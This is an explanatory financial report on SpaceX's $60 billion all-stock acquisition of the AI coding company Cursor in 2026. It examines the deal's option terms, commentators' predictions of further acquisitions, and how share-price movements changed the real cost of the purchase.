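# SpaceX's purchase of Cursor and the prediction of an AI acquisition spree

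## What did SpaceX buy, and on what terms?

On 16 June 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, agreed to buy Anysphere, Inc., the San Francisco company that makes the AI coding tool Cursor. SpaceX paid $60 billion in its own shares, which had started trading four days before the agreement. The purchase closed on 14 August 2026. Anysphere did business under the name of its product, so "Cursor" means both the company and the tool. SpaceX renamed the app Grok Build in November 2026.

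Commentators drew two conclusions from the deal in June. One was that SpaceX would use its highly priced shares to buy many more AI companies. The other was that coding agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step programming tasks with limited supervision, had replaced chatbots as the main source of AI's commercial value. How much the Cursor purchase supports either conclusion depends partly on its terms, which are more unusual than the headline price suggests.

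### Cursor before the sale

Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Aman Sanger and Arvid Lunnemark founded Anysphere in 2022 as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The following year they launched Cursor, a program for writing and editing code. A developer describes a change in plain English, and Cursor's agent searches the project's files, edits them and runs commands to make the change. The user chooses among language models made by Cursor and by several competing companies.

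OpenAI's start-up fund led the first sizeable investment in Cursor, $8 million, in October 2023. Investors valued the company at $400 million in mid-2024, and by November 2024 several venture capital firms were bidding at about $2.5 billion. Thrive Capital led a $900 million round at $9.9 billion in June 2025, and a $2.3 billion round in November 2025 valued the company at $29.3 billion. Quartz reported that by April 2026 Cursor was raising another $2 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, with Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and Thrive Capital set to take part.

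SpaceX's $60 billion was thus about double Cursor's valuation in its last completed funding round, but no more than a fifth above the valuation at which professional investors were about to buy in. The price and the earlier valuations are not quite comparable, because investors in a funding round buy a small share of a company, and the headline valuation applies the price of that share to the whole. The $2.3 billion raised in November 2025, for example, bought roughly 8% of Cursor. A buyer of the whole company usually pays extra for control.

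According to Quartz, Microsoft had looked at buying Cursor but decided against a formal bid, and Cursor had turned OpenAI away twice because Cursor's leaders wanted to stay independent. By then Cursor had grown closer to Musk's companies. It had trained its newest model on tens of thousands of chips belonging to xAI, Musk's AI company, and two of its senior engineers had left to work there.

### How a rocket company came to own an AI laboratory

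xAI makes the Grok chatbot and the models behind it. It reached SpaceX in two steps, both of them deals among companies that Musk already controlled. First xAI took over X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk had bought in 2022 for $44 billion, as Fortune (2026) noted. Then SpaceX took over xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dates the first step to 28 March 2025 and the second to 2 February 2026. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes the xAI merger as all-stock, meaning that the sellers received the buyer's shares and not cash. SpaceX had therefore already paid for one AI company in shares before it paid for Cursor the same way. It later renamed the business SpaceXAI, and then SpaceXSI.

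Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) connected the merger with a plan for data centres in orbit. Axios also reported that SpaceX lost $4.9 billion on revenue of $18.67 billion in 2025, and another $4.27 billion in the first three months of 2026. The 2025 figures include xAI and X, which SpaceX did not own that year, because accounting rules for companies under common control led SpaceX to recast its past results as if it had. Morningstar put the AI segment's 2025 loss at $6.4 billion and reported that SpaceX's cash had fallen from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in a single quarter.

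SpaceX replenished its cash through an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It priced the shares at $135 on 11 June 2026, and trading began the next day. CBS News' *SpaceX to buy AI coding assistant Cursor for $60 billion* called it the largest IPO in history and said it raised $75 billion. Other accounts give $85.7 billion or $86.2 billion, and all three figures are correct because they measure different things.

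Underwriters, the banks that sell a new share issue to investors, usually get an option to buy extra shares from the company at the offering price. They sell more shares than the basic offering contains. If the market price then rises, they use the option to supply the surplus; if it falls, they can buy the surplus in the market, which supports the price. SpaceX's underwriters could buy up to 83,333,333 extra shares, equal to 15% of the basic offering. SpaceX announced on 15 June that they had bought them all (*Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering*, 2026).

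| | Basic offering | With the extra shares |
|---|---|---|
| Shares sold | 555,555,555 | 638,888,888 |
| Value at $135 a share | $75.0 billion | $86.2 billion |
| SpaceX's proceeds after costs | $74.4 billion | $85.7 billion |

The share counts and after-cost figures come from the early June version of SpaceX's prospectus (*S-1/A#2*), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. The middle row is each share count multiplied by the $135 share price. The extra shares raised about as much after costs as before, because the underwriters charged no commission on them. SpaceX's 15 June announcement described the $85.7 billion as "gross" proceeds, but gross proceeds at $135 a share are $86.2 billion, so the word looks like a mistake.

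Musk kept control of SpaceX through the IPO. Class A shares, the kind SpaceX sold to the public and later gave to Cursor's owners, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. Musk holds more than 90% of Class B, and SpaceX calculated that he would have about 82% of all votes afterward. With that majority, no outside shareholder could have stopped him from buying Cursor, or could stop a later purchase.

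### The April option

SpaceX secured the right to buy Cursor well before the IPO. On 21 April 2026, it disclosed an option to buy the company for $60 billion or pay it $10 billion instead, Reuters reported that day. The announcement was based on two linked contracts.

Under the compute agreement, SpaceX would supply Cursor with computing capacity in its data centres, and the two companies would work together to improve existing models, including Grok, and possibly build new ones. SpaceX had capacity to offer. In May it agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips to the AI company Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, and it told investors that it still had enough for its own models.

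The option agreement gave SpaceX the right, but not the duty, to buy Cursor at a price fixed in advance, which makes it a call option. Someone who decides not to use an ordinary call option loses only what the option cost, but SpaceX stood to lose much more. If it ended the agreement, or if Cursor ended it because SpaceX had seriously broken its terms, SpaceX would owe Cursor a $1.5 billion termination fee and an $8.5 billion "deferred services fee" under the compute agreement. These fees make up the $10 billion in the April announcement.

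By June, SpaceX could either issue $60 billion of new shares and own Cursor, or pay $10 billion in fees and own none of it. On that arithmetic, the purchase made sense if Cursor was worth more than $50 billion to SpaceX, which was roughly what venture investors had been ready to value it at in April. The form of payment also favored buying. Once the IPO had gone through, SpaceX would have had to pay the $10 billion in cash, nearly two thirds of what it held at the end of March, whereas the purchase would use no cash. (Had the IPO not gone through by the time the fees fell due, SpaceX could have paid them in shares.) When SpaceX exercised the option in June, it was therefore choosing the more likely of two outcomes it had agreed to in April. That makes the exercise weaker evidence of a new appetite for acquisitions than its timing, days after the IPO, suggested.

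*SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), by the data firm PitchBook, treats the April deal as a bet on a training run. In that account, SpaceX would acquire Cursor if Cursor used the AI unit's supercomputer to build a coding model as good as the best, and would not if the training failed. SpaceX's own summary in the prospectus contains no such test and leaves the choice with SpaceX. A disappointing model might have changed SpaceX's mind, but backing out would have cost it $10 billion.

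Reports also differed on timing. In May, Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who expected SpaceX to go ahead 30 days after its shares began trading, which would have meant July. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Pounces on $60 Billion Cursor Takeover Days After IPO* (2026) later reported that SpaceX had up to 30 days after its market debut to decide, and that it did so within two trading days.

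### The merger agreement and the closing

The agreement of 16 June turned the option into a binding merger. Each Cursor share, whether common or preferred (the kind venture investors usually hold, with extra rights), would convert into SpaceX Class A shares. The contract fixed the total at $60 billion, but the number of SpaceX shares would depend on their average closing price over the seven trading days before the merger closed. This average would be weighted by volume, so days of heavy trading would count for more. At an average of $150, for example, $60 billion comes to 400 million shares, and at $120, 500 million.

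Using a seven-day average kept one day of unusual trading in a newly listed stock from determining how many shares Cursor's owners would receive. Because the dollar amount was fixed, they would lose nothing if SpaceX's shares fell between June and the closing. They would receive more shares, and SpaceX's existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company. After the closing, Cursor's owners would gain or lose with the share price like other shareholders.

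SpaceX expected to close the deal in the third quarter of 2026, once regulators had approved it. RTTNews listed a $10 billion termination fee among the merger's terms. That amount equals the two April fees combined, so it was probably the same obligation carried forward.

Regulators seem to have caused little delay. US law requires companies to notify the antitrust authorities of a merger this large and then wait, normally for 30 days, before completing it. The trade publication SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Platform* (2026) reported on 13 August that SpaceX had finished the regulatory steps. The merger took effect the next day, 59 days after signing. In-depth antitrust investigations tend to run for many months, so the authorities probably did not open one. The seven trading days that set the price ran from 5 to 13 August. Cursor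 became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, which issued about 389 million shares for Cursor's outstanding stock. Those shares carry well under 1% of the votes in SpaceX.

Some reports called this the largest purchase ever of a company backed by venture capital, and others ranked it second. More careful coverage avoided a rank. Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026), which reported the closing, called it "one of the largest tech acquisitions ever". The rankings may differ because of xAI, which had also raised venture money and which press reports in February valued at about $250 billion in its merger with SpaceX. If that merger counts, Cursor ranks second at best. But Musk controlled both companies, and among deals between independent companies, Cursor would probably rank first, at nearly twice the $32 billion that Google agreed in 2025 to pay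 for the security company Wiz.

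## Who said in June 2026 that more purchases would follow, and why?

Most of the predictions appeared on 16 June or shortly after, when the merger announcement was still recent. Several commentators wrote that SpaceX could now easily buy other companies, but fewer predicted that it would. Only one both listed likely targets and suggested how quickly the purchases might follow.

### The predictions

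Rich Duprey made the boldest forecast. In *SpaceX Launches Start of Acquisition Spree with Cursor After Historic IPO*, written for the private-investor website 24/7 Wall St., he called the Cursor purchase an "opening move" and said it would not be surprising if SpaceX announced more deals "in rapid succession".

SpaceX believes that AI is advancing faster than the supply of computing equipment, and Musk estimates that all the world's chip factories produce about 2% of the chips SpaceX will eventually need. From this, Duprey inferred that SpaceX was short of time and would buy what it could not build quickly enough. It could also afford to, since Cursor cost little more than 2% of SpaceX's market value, which he put at $2.7 trillion. He then picked four listed companies to match what he thought SpaceX lacked.

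| Company | Its business | What Duprey thought SpaceX would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Designs and makes processors | Chip design, factories and packaging |
| Tesla | Makes electric cars; Musk runs it | Driving data for training AI, and robotics expertise |
| CoreWeave | Rents out computing capacity for AI | Data-centre infrastructure and AI chips |
| GlobalFoundries | Makes chips to other companies' designs | More manufacturing capacity |

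Duprey granted that purchases on the scale of Intel or Tesla would face regulatory, financial and operational hurdles. He gave no number of deals and no deadline, but he named companies and described a pace, which makes his forecast easier to check than others published that week. The page carrying his forecast also advertised an analyst's list of ten AI stocks that left out SpaceX. Duprey is a former police officer who has written about shares for some 20 years, for sites such as The Motley Fool. Such sites need readers who want to know what to buy next, which is a reason to give his confidence less weight than his argument.

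In *SpaceX’ surging stock paid for the $60 billion Cursor acquisition*, a news report for the business magazine Fortune, Lazarus (2026) made a more careful claim. She called SpaceX's shares a "supercurrency" for acquisitions and the Cursor deal the first demonstration of what Musk could do with it. Franco Granda, the PitchBook analyst who covers SpaceX, told her that the deal "shows the playbook", meaning that SpaceX could now buy a company of Cursor's size without using its cash, borrowing, or spending the IPO money. Granda did not name a next target or say that there would be one. PitchBook sells research to professional investors, and in April Granda had written its sceptical note on the deal.

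Tammy Madsen, a management professor at Santa Clara University, had the least commercial interest in the prediction of anyone Lazarus quoted. She could not say what else Musk would want to add. She said Grok was performing worse than rival tools and many AI companies were forming partnerships. Yet she "wouldn't expect him to stop", because he had always favored high risk for high reward. Her prediction was based on Musk's temperament and did not specify how many purchases would follow.

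*SpaceX’s surging stock just turned its valuation into an acquisition weapon*, published by the technology news site The Next Web, described a loop in which a high share price makes purchases cheaper, the purchases make SpaceX more valuable, and the share price rises again. It quoted the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman, who had written on X that SpaceX's ability to make worthwhile acquisitions was a core part of its value. International Business Times UK's *SpaceX's $60 Billion Cursor Deal Comes With a Twist* quoted him further: "Value begets value. Talent begets talent." Ackman was explaining why the shares might deserve their price, but his reasoning assumes more deals, since the ability to buy companies is worth little if SpaceX never uses it.

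SpaceX's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, according to International Business Times UK, but the purchase probably didn't cause most of that rise, so it is weak evidence that the loop had begun. The rise was worth about $400 billion, more than six times the $60 billion price of Cursor, and investors are very unlikely to have thought the purchase created that much value.

An unsigned article on a trade site, TechDefused's *SpaceX IPO'd four days ago*, added that SpaceX would do well to spend its shares soon, before any quarterly results disappointed investors. TechDefused called this Musk's usual method and cited Tesla's purchase of the solar company SolarCity. That is a poor precedent, because Tesla bought SolarCity in 2016, six years after its own IPO, and Musk was already SolarCity's chairman. Tesla could also have used its highly valued shares to buy large companies after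 the share price soared in 2020, but it bought only small ones over the next five years.

No prominent commentator seems to have predicted in June that SpaceX would stop at Cursor. The closest to a dissenter was the Fortune editor Shawn Tully, who expected more deals but thought them a bad idea. On 4 June, before the shares traded, Tully (2026) wrote in *A single new sentence in SpaceX’s amended IPO filing* that SpaceX meant to use "what could be vastly overvalued shares" to pay for expansion. He thought a merger with Tesla was a strong possibility. He estimated that, at the market values of the time, SpaceX's shareholders would have given up around 45% of their company for a carmaker that had earned $3.9 billion in the past year.

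There were also fewer independent commentators than articles. International Business Times UK, for example, took Granda's remarks from Fortune. These writers shared a four-part argument: SpaceX had the means to buy more companies, a motive to do so, nobody to stop it, and a plan it had already announced.

### Means

SpaceX had the means to buy more companies. According to Lazarus, its market value was $2.51 trillion at the close of trading on 15 June, about $740 billion more than at the IPO price. The IPO proceeds and the cash SpaceX held at the end of March totaled roughly $101 billion.

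SpaceX had other uses for much of the cash. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its prospectus filed on 3 June, shows capital spending of $10.1 billion in the first three months of the year, $7.7 billion of it on AI. SpaceX also had to repay a $20 billion loan by September 2027, unless it extended the term. It told investors that it would spend the IPO money on AI computing, launch facilities and rockets, and satellites. Anything left over would go to general corporate purposes, and any cash acquisition would have to be funded from that remainder.

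SpaceX had no such shortage of shares. Its charter allowed it to issue 36.1 billion Class A shares, and about 7.5 billion existed after the IPO. Even with enough set aside to convert every Class B share into Class A, SpaceX could issue more than 20 billion new Class A shares, well above the 13.2 billion shares of both classes that existed at the time.

Those shares would buy less if their price fell, and Lazarus noted that the advantage would last only while the price stayed high. OpenAI and Anthropic might gain the same advantage, because both had begun going public and could use listed shares to pay for companies.

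### Motive

Duprey's case for the chipmakers conflicts with its own arithmetic. If all the world's chip factories produce 2% of what SpaceX will need, Intel and GlobalFoundries would supply less than that, and even buying every existing one would leave 98% of the need unmet. SpaceX would have to build new factories, which it had already said it intended to do.

SpaceX announced the project, called Terafab, with Tesla in March 2026, and Intel joined in April to contribute its knowledge of designing, making and packaging chips. The long-term goal is to produce enough computing hardware each year to draw one terawatt of electricity. At the time, SpaceX's two big AI data centres drew about one gigawatt, a thousandth as much. The partnership gave SpaceX a way to get Intel's useful expertise without buying the company, but it was loose. SpaceX disclosed that it had agreed only a general framework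 with Tesla, and that each specific project would need its own negotiations. If those talks went badly, buying a chipmaker would look more attractive.

GlobalFoundries fits the need less well because in 2018 it stopped developing the most advanced manufacturing processes, which the leading AI chips depend on. CoreWeave is also an odd match, because SpaceX was already renting out spare capacity to Anthropic and told investors that it expected to sign more contracts like that. SpaceX might have wanted CoreWeave to expand this rental business, but hardly to relieve a shortage.

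The motive is stronger for software. SpaceX's AI unit was behind its rivals in coding tools, and Cursor had the customers it lacked. Granda added a defensive reason, that paying in highly priced shares was an easy way to keep competitors from owning Cursor. He thought this held almost regardless of whether Composer, Cursor's own AI model, ever caught up with the best. The same reasoning would apply to any other company that SpaceX's rivals might want, if there were few like it. This reasoning favors AI start-ups, and none of Duprey's four targets is one.

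SpaceX also had a long habit of making things itself. It designs and makes a large part of its rockets, satellites and user terminals, and it told investors in the prospectus, "At our core, we are builders." It bought few companies in its first two decades, among them Swarm Technologies, a small satellite operator, in 2021.

### Musk's voting control

Granda said that Musk's voting control "removes the last bit of friction" and would let SpaceX move faster than any ordinary company of its size. The rules in the prospectus support his view. Musk's Class B shares carry most of the votes and let him elect a majority of the board. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman. Nasdaq, where the shares trade, does not require a company controlled this way to have a majority of independent directors.

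Even a very large purchase would meet little resistance inside SpaceX. Nasdaq generally requires a shareholder vote when a company pays for an acquisition with new shares equal to 20% or more of those outstanding, but Musk could win that vote alone. Shareholders who thought a purchase harmful would struggle to challenge it in court, because to sue on the company's behalf they must together own at least 3% of SpaceX, worth about $53 billion at the IPO price.

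Musk's votes at SpaceX don't let him force another company's owners to sell or a competition authority to approve a deal. Shareholders of Intel, CoreWeave and GlobalFoundries would expect a good price. Buying Tesla would be especially awkward because Musk runs it without owning a majority, and some of its investors would suspect him of favoring SpaceX. Tesla shareholders suspected him of favoring SolarCity when Tesla bought it in 2016. Their lawsuit lasted until 2023, when Delaware's highest court ruled for Musk.

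Musk already controlled SpaceX's votes long before the IPO, throughout the years when it bought very little. His control explains how SpaceX could act quickly once he had decided on a purchase, but it is no reason to expect him to decide on more.

### Did SpaceX announce a plan to buy companies?

Duprey wrote that SpaceX's prospectus had "specifically highlighted acquisitions as a key component of future growth", but the prospectus's wording is weaker. With wording as strong as Duprey described, the prediction would need little other support.

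In the summary at the front, SpaceX lists its growth strategies. Its seven AI strategies include selling more to businesses and governments, putting data centres in orbit, and designing and making its own chips. Acquisitions are not on the list. The summary does describe the agreement with Cursor as an extension of SpaceX's strategy to own the computing hardware, the models and the applications. Buying companies is therefore one possible way to pursue that strategy, but not a policy in itself.

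SpaceX's prospectus has a passage on acquisitions among its risk factors, the section where a company lists what could go wrong. Lawyers draft these warnings broadly so that investors cannot later complain that the company hid a danger. SpaceX warned that its purchases might bring unexpected debts or lawsuits, distract managers, or fail to deliver the expected benefits. On 1 June, it added to this passage the sentence that Tully noticed: "We may issue a significant amount of equity in connection with future transactions." Tully reported that Wall Street observers, whom he did not name, thought the sentence too strong to be boilerplate.

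They had a point about the word "significant". Companies going public routinely warn that they may pay for acquisitions in shares, and many use milder terms. But SpaceX had reason to choose a strong word. It already had two large share payments in prospect, so the warning would have been accurate even if it never made another deal. It had promised the satellite company EchoStar about 262 million shares, plus cash, for radio spectrum licences, and Cursor would require another 444 million at the IPO price. Together that is about 706 million shares, more than SpaceX sold in the IPO.

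A different risk factor comes closer to Duprey's reading. In it, SpaceX wrote that it was continuing to undertake "acquisitions and other integration initiatives" to speed up its AI work. This shows that SpaceX regarded buying companies as one way to do so, but the phrase appears in a long list that also includes staff changes and reorganizations, in a passage warning that such efforts might fail. An investor could fairly have concluded that SpaceX was open to more purchases, but Duprey presented them as a plan.

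### The deal was already agreed

The main objection to reading the Cursor purchase as the start of a spree is that the purchase followed from the April option, which SpaceX signed before its shares were publicly traded. Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* dates the signing to 19 April, 54 days before trading began.

On 4 June, Tully had called the purchase highly likely because of the $10 billion in fees for backing out. SpaceX would probably have exercised the option even without plans for more acquisitions, so the announcement did little to show whether it planned any.

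Those who saw a new policy could reply that SpaceX took only two trading days of the 30 days it was allowed. "The speed is the point," TechDefused wrote, meaning that SpaceX was hurrying to spend its shares while they were expensive. But signing in June did not lock in June's share price, because the number of shares depended on the price just before the August closing. Hurrying could only bring the closing forward. The holder of an option can also usually gain by waiting, because new information may arrive before the deadline. SpaceX gave up nearly all of its waiting time, which suggests it had made up its mind well before the IPO, as the objection claims.

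A stronger objection is that SpaceX was already an acquirer before its IPO. It agreed to pay EchoStar partly in shares in September 2025, bought xAI with shares in February 2026, and signed the Cursor option in April. These three large deals all involved its own shares and came in under eight months, before those shares had a public price. This weakens Duprey's claim that the Cursor deal opened a new phase, but it leaves Madsen's more modest expectation, that Musk would carry on buying, largely intact. Still, three deals are limited evidence for predicting more. EchoStar was selling licences, and xAI already belonged to Musk's group of companies, so Cursor was the only independent business SpaceX set out to buy.

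## How does a rising share price make an acquisition cheaper?

When a company buys another with its own shares, the sellers become part owners of the buyer. SpaceX and Cursor set the purchase price in dollars, so a higher SpaceX share price would let SpaceX issue fewer shares and leave its existing shareholders with more of the company. Ackman and Granda were right about this in June. But issuing fewer shares doesn't lower the cost if each share is worth more. SpaceX's share price also fell so far before the closing that most or all of the saving in shares disappeared.

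### The arithmetic of paying in shares

If the agreed price is V and the buyer's share price is P, the buyer issues N = V / P new shares. If S shares existed before the purchase, S + N exist afterward, and the sellers own N / (S + N) of the enlarged company. Each existing shareholder's percentage shrinks by the same fraction, which is the dilution.

SpaceX's shares closed at $192.46 on 15 June, the day before the merger agreement. Lazarus reported a market value of $2.51 trillion for that day, which implies about 13.04 billion existing shares (S). At the IPO price of $135, SpaceX would issue 444 million new shares to pay $60 billion, giving Cursor's owners 3.3% of the company. At $192.46, it would issue 312 million, giving them 2.3%. Someone who owned 1% of SpaceX before the deal would own 0.967% afterward at the lower price and 0.977% at the higher one.

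Estimates of the dilution depended on SpaceX's assumed value. Tully, writing in Fortune (2026) before the shares traded, expected about 3.5%. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* divided the $60 billion price by SpaceX's whole market value and got 5% in April, when SpaceX's last valuation was $1.25 trillion, but only about 2% in June, though the price had not changed. If the April contract had fixed a number of SpaceX shares instead of a dollar price, those shares would have been worth nearly twice as much by mid-June, and the gain would have gone to Cursor's owners rather than SpaceX's shareholders.

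### How many shares did Cursor cost?

SpaceX issued 389,289,254 shares for Cursor's outstanding stock, or 2.9% of the enlarged company. Its total share count rose by about the same number. SpaceX had 13.18 billion shares of both classes on 28 July, according to *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value* (Nordqvist, 2026), and 13.58 billion on 15 October, according to its third-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026).

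Dividing $60 billion by 389 million gives $154, which looks like the average share price that set the exchange. It is only an upper limit, because the $60 billion also had to cover awards to Cursor's employees. Nordqvist, working from SpaceX's closing filing, described the $60 billion as Cursor's value on a "fully diluted basis", which counts shares that employees may receive later as well as those that already exist. Employees had already earned awards that became 1.75 million SpaceX shares. They also held about 29.1 million stock units that they would earn by staying, and options on another 44.4 million shares. (These figures are in SpaceX shares, after conversion.)

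If the $60 billion covered all of these, the average price was between about $129 and $143, depending on the options' exercise prices. Someone who uses an option has to pay its exercise price, so an option is worth less than a share. If exercise prices were near zero, the options would count almost as full shares, making the total 465 million and the average price $129. If they were near the market price, the options would add almost nothing, making the total 420 million and the average $143. Trading in early August also points to a price well below $154, and probably to the lower part of this range.

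| | SpaceX shares | Sellers' part of SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| $60 billion at $192.46 (15 June) | 312 million | 2.3% |
| $60 billion at $135 (IPO price) | 444 million | 3.3% |
| Closing, outstanding stock only | 389 million | 2.9% |
| Closing, with employee awards | 420–465 million | 3.1–3.4% |

The 389 million figure leaves out most of the awards, so the 12% saving it implies against the 444 million shares needed at the $135 IPO price is too high. With the awards included, SpaceX saved at most 24 million shares, compared with the 133 million that the June price had seemed to save. At worst, it committed about 20 million more shares than it would have at the IPO price.

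### The share price from June to December

The shares rose quickly and then lost all of the gain. MarketBeat's *SpaceX (SPCX) 10K Form and Latest SEC Filings 2026* (2026) shows a first-day close of $160.95, 19% above the IPO price. Fortune (2026) reported a peak of $211 a few days later. The $211 figure is probably a closing price, because the 16% rise reported for 16 June would have taken the shares to about $223 during the day.

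SpaceX's shares had fallen roughly 50% from that peak by 4 August, when it published its first quarterly results as a listed company, Fortune reported. They fell almost 14% more the next day, to their lowest price yet, according to a German market report that the sales-data company Autobound (2026) summarized. 5 August was also the first of the seven trading days that set the price for Cursor, so the shares must have recovered strongly over the following week for the average to reach even $129.

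| Date in 2026 | SpaceX share price |
|---|---|
| 11 June | $135 (IPO price) |
| 12 June | $160.95 |
| 15 June | $192.46 |
| Mid-June peak | $211 |
| Early August | roughly half the peak |
| 23 September | $148.36 |
| 23 October | $147.49 |
| 27 November | $127.44 |
| 4 December | about $132 |

The share price also swung in the autumn. The September and October prices, from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Shares Fall 0.59% Over Monthlong Period Through Oct. 23* (2026), are almost identical, but the shares closed near $172 at one point between them and fell 9% on 22 October. The late November price comes from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026). On 4 December the shares were slightly below the IPO price, based on the percentage change in EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17.* (2026).

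Because the price was fixed in dollars, SpaceX's existing shareholders bore nearly all the risk of these share price movements until the deal closed. The fall diluted their holdings because SpaceX had to issue between 108 and 153 million more shares than it would have at the June price.

Since then Cursor's owners have shared the risk. Each $10 move in the share price changes the value of their 389 million shares by $3.9 billion. Those who kept their shares lost about $8 billion between 23 October and 27 November. Cursor's employees also carry this risk on awards they have yet to earn, and an option is not worth exercising while the share price is below its exercise price.

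### Few shares to trade

SpaceX's share price in June came from trading in a small part of the company. SpaceX sold only about 5% of its shares in the IPO, and most other holders had signed lock-up agreements, promises not to sell for a set period afterward. The $2.51 trillion market value was the June share price multiplied by all 13 billion shares.

Edward Miller's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977) explains why a small supply of shares can raise their price. Investors disagree about what a company is worth, and those who think its shares are too expensive can bet against them by borrowing shares and selling them. This is difficult and costly when few shares are available to borrow, so the optimists set the price. The fewer shares there are, the fewer optimists it takes to buy them all, and the higher the price can be. When more shares become available, the price has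 to fall far enough to attract investors who think the company is worth less. The financial site Rallies made the same argument about SpaceX in June, predicting that about 2 billion more shares would become available within 90 days and end a "scarcity-driven rally".

About 912 million SpaceX shares came out of lock-up on 6 August. Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) had warned that this would more than double the number of shares the public could trade. Another 319 million followed on 20 August. Autobound listed a further 319 million for 9 September and more releases for 24 September, 9 October and 24 October. The main lock-up was due to end on 8 December. Musk's shares stay locked until June 2027.

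The three releases up to 9 September totalled 1.55 billion shares, fewer than Rallies had predicted. Some releases depended on the share price, so its fall may have prevented some shares from being released. The number of tradable shares still more than tripled, from 639 million to about 2.2 billion, not counting those SpaceX issued for Cursor.

The timing fits Miller's account only loosely. The shares had lost half their value before the first lock-up ended on 6 August, and they rose more than 6% that day. Investors knew the date in advance, so some probably sold early, but the results of 4 August could equally explain the fall on the 5th. Share prices usually fall only slightly when a lock-up ends. Laura Field and Gordon Hanka studied 1,948 lock-ups in *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001) and found an average fall of about 1.5% around the expiry date, after allowing for movements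 in the wider market. SpaceX had unusually few shares to trade, so a larger effect is plausible, but the lock-ups probably don't explain the whole fall.

### Did Cursor cost Musk "almost nothing"?

Lazarus wrote that "in theory, the deal has cost Musk almost nothing". SpaceX's market value had risen by about $740 billion since the IPO, more than ten times Cursor's price. But that gain doesn't offset the cost, because Musk and the other shareholders would have had it whether or not they bought Cursor. Someone whose house has gone up by $740,000 and who then signs over a $60,000 share of it is $60,000 poorer than if they had kept the whole house.

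What the purchase really cost depends on what a SpaceX share was worth, which may differ from its market price. Call that true value v, and call Cursor's value to SpaceX C. Before the purchase, all the shares together are worth S × v. Afterward they are worth S × v + C, divided among S + N shares. Existing shareholders come out even or better if

(S × v + C) / (S + N) ≥ v

which simplifies to C ≥ N × v. In words, Cursor has to be worth at least the number of new shares times the true value of each. That product is the cost.

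A high share price makes an acquisition cheaper only to the extent that the price is too high. If the June market price of $192.46 was right, the 312 million shares cost SpaceX's owners the full $60 billion. A higher price, if also right, would have meant fewer shares, each worth more, and the same total cost. But if the shares were really worth $135, the same 312 million shares cost SpaceX's owners only $42 billion, and Cursor's owners, who thought they were getting $60 billion, bear the $18 billion difference.

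The investment research firm Morningstar thought SpaceX's share price was much too high. Its note on the purchase, *SpaceX*, estimated the shares' fair value at $62, down from $63 before the deal, and called the acquisition "more or less value-neutral". If the purchase was neutral at that value, the formula implies, using the June share price, that Cursor was worth about $19 billion to SpaceX, a third of the headline figure. Morningstar's estimates depended heavily on its assumptions, though. In its best case, where the AI business does very well, the purchase raised SpaceX's value from $154 a share to $169.

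All of this uses the June price, and SpaceX paid at the August one. With between 420 and 465 million shares committed, the costs look like this:

| If a SpaceX share was really worth | Cost at the June price | Cost at the closing |
|---|---|---|
| $192.46 | $60 billion | $81–89 billion |
| $135 | $42 billion | $57–63 billion |
| $62 | $19 billion | $26–29 billion |

The closing figures slightly overstate the cost of the purchase itself, since some of the unearned awards are pay for future work. But if the shares were worth their IPO price, almost all of the $18 billion discount had disappeared. If $192.46 was the right price in June, SpaceX overpaid in August, because it handed over shares when they were far too cheap. SpaceX got Cursor at a large discount only if the shares were still much too expensive after falling by a third or more, as Morningstar's $62 valuation implies. Even then,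 the purchase cost more than $25 billion, and Musk bore part of that cost in proportion to his stake.

Paying in shares saved SpaceX cash, which is useful to a company spending heavily on data centres. It held $51.3 billion in cash and equivalents on 30 September, according to its quarterly report, and buying Cursor with cash would have taken all of that and more, possibly from selling other investments. But SpaceX would have had this advantage at almost any share price.

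### Can purchases keep pushing the price up?

The Next Web described a loop in which a rising share price makes acquisitions cheaper and cheap acquisitions raise the share price further. American conglomerates, companies that bought unrelated businesses, relied on a similar loop in the 1960s.

Suppose a company has 100 shares and earns $100 a year, or $1 a share. Investors expect it to grow fast and pay 30 times earnings, so a share costs $30. The company issues about 33 new shares to buy a slower-growing company that also earns $100 a year but costs only 10 times earnings, or $1,000. The combined company earns $200 on 133 shares, or about $1.50 a share. Earnings per share have risen by half, though neither business has improved. If investors mistake this for growth and keep paying 30 times earnings, the share price rises to $45, and the company needs fewer new shares for another purchase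 at the same price.

The trick depends on investors valuing whatever the company buys as highly as they value the company itself. SpaceX made losses, so the comparison has to use revenue. In mid-June its market value was about 134 times its 2025 revenue. Cursor cost about 23 times its annualized revenue from businesses, by Nordqvist's calculation. If investors had valued Cursor's $2.6 billion of revenue as they valued SpaceX's, a $60 billion purchase would have added $350 billion to SpaceX's market value. They had no good reason to do so, because they were paying for SpaceX's prospects in rockets, satellites and orbital data centres, and a change of owner alone does not make revenue from coding subscriptions worth six times as much.

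Without that mistake, a purchase raises the share price only if it is worth more than it costs, and Cursor was too small to raise it much even if it was a great success. If Cursor had proved worth $120 billion, double its price, SpaceX's shares would have gained about $4.50 on the June price, or 2.3%. They often moved more than that in a day. To keep the loop going, SpaceX would have to make much larger purchases, each bigger than the last because the company itself would be growing. The conglomerates ran into this problem. Shares in Ling-Temco-Vought, one of the most active buyers, lost more than 90% of their value between 1967 and 1970.

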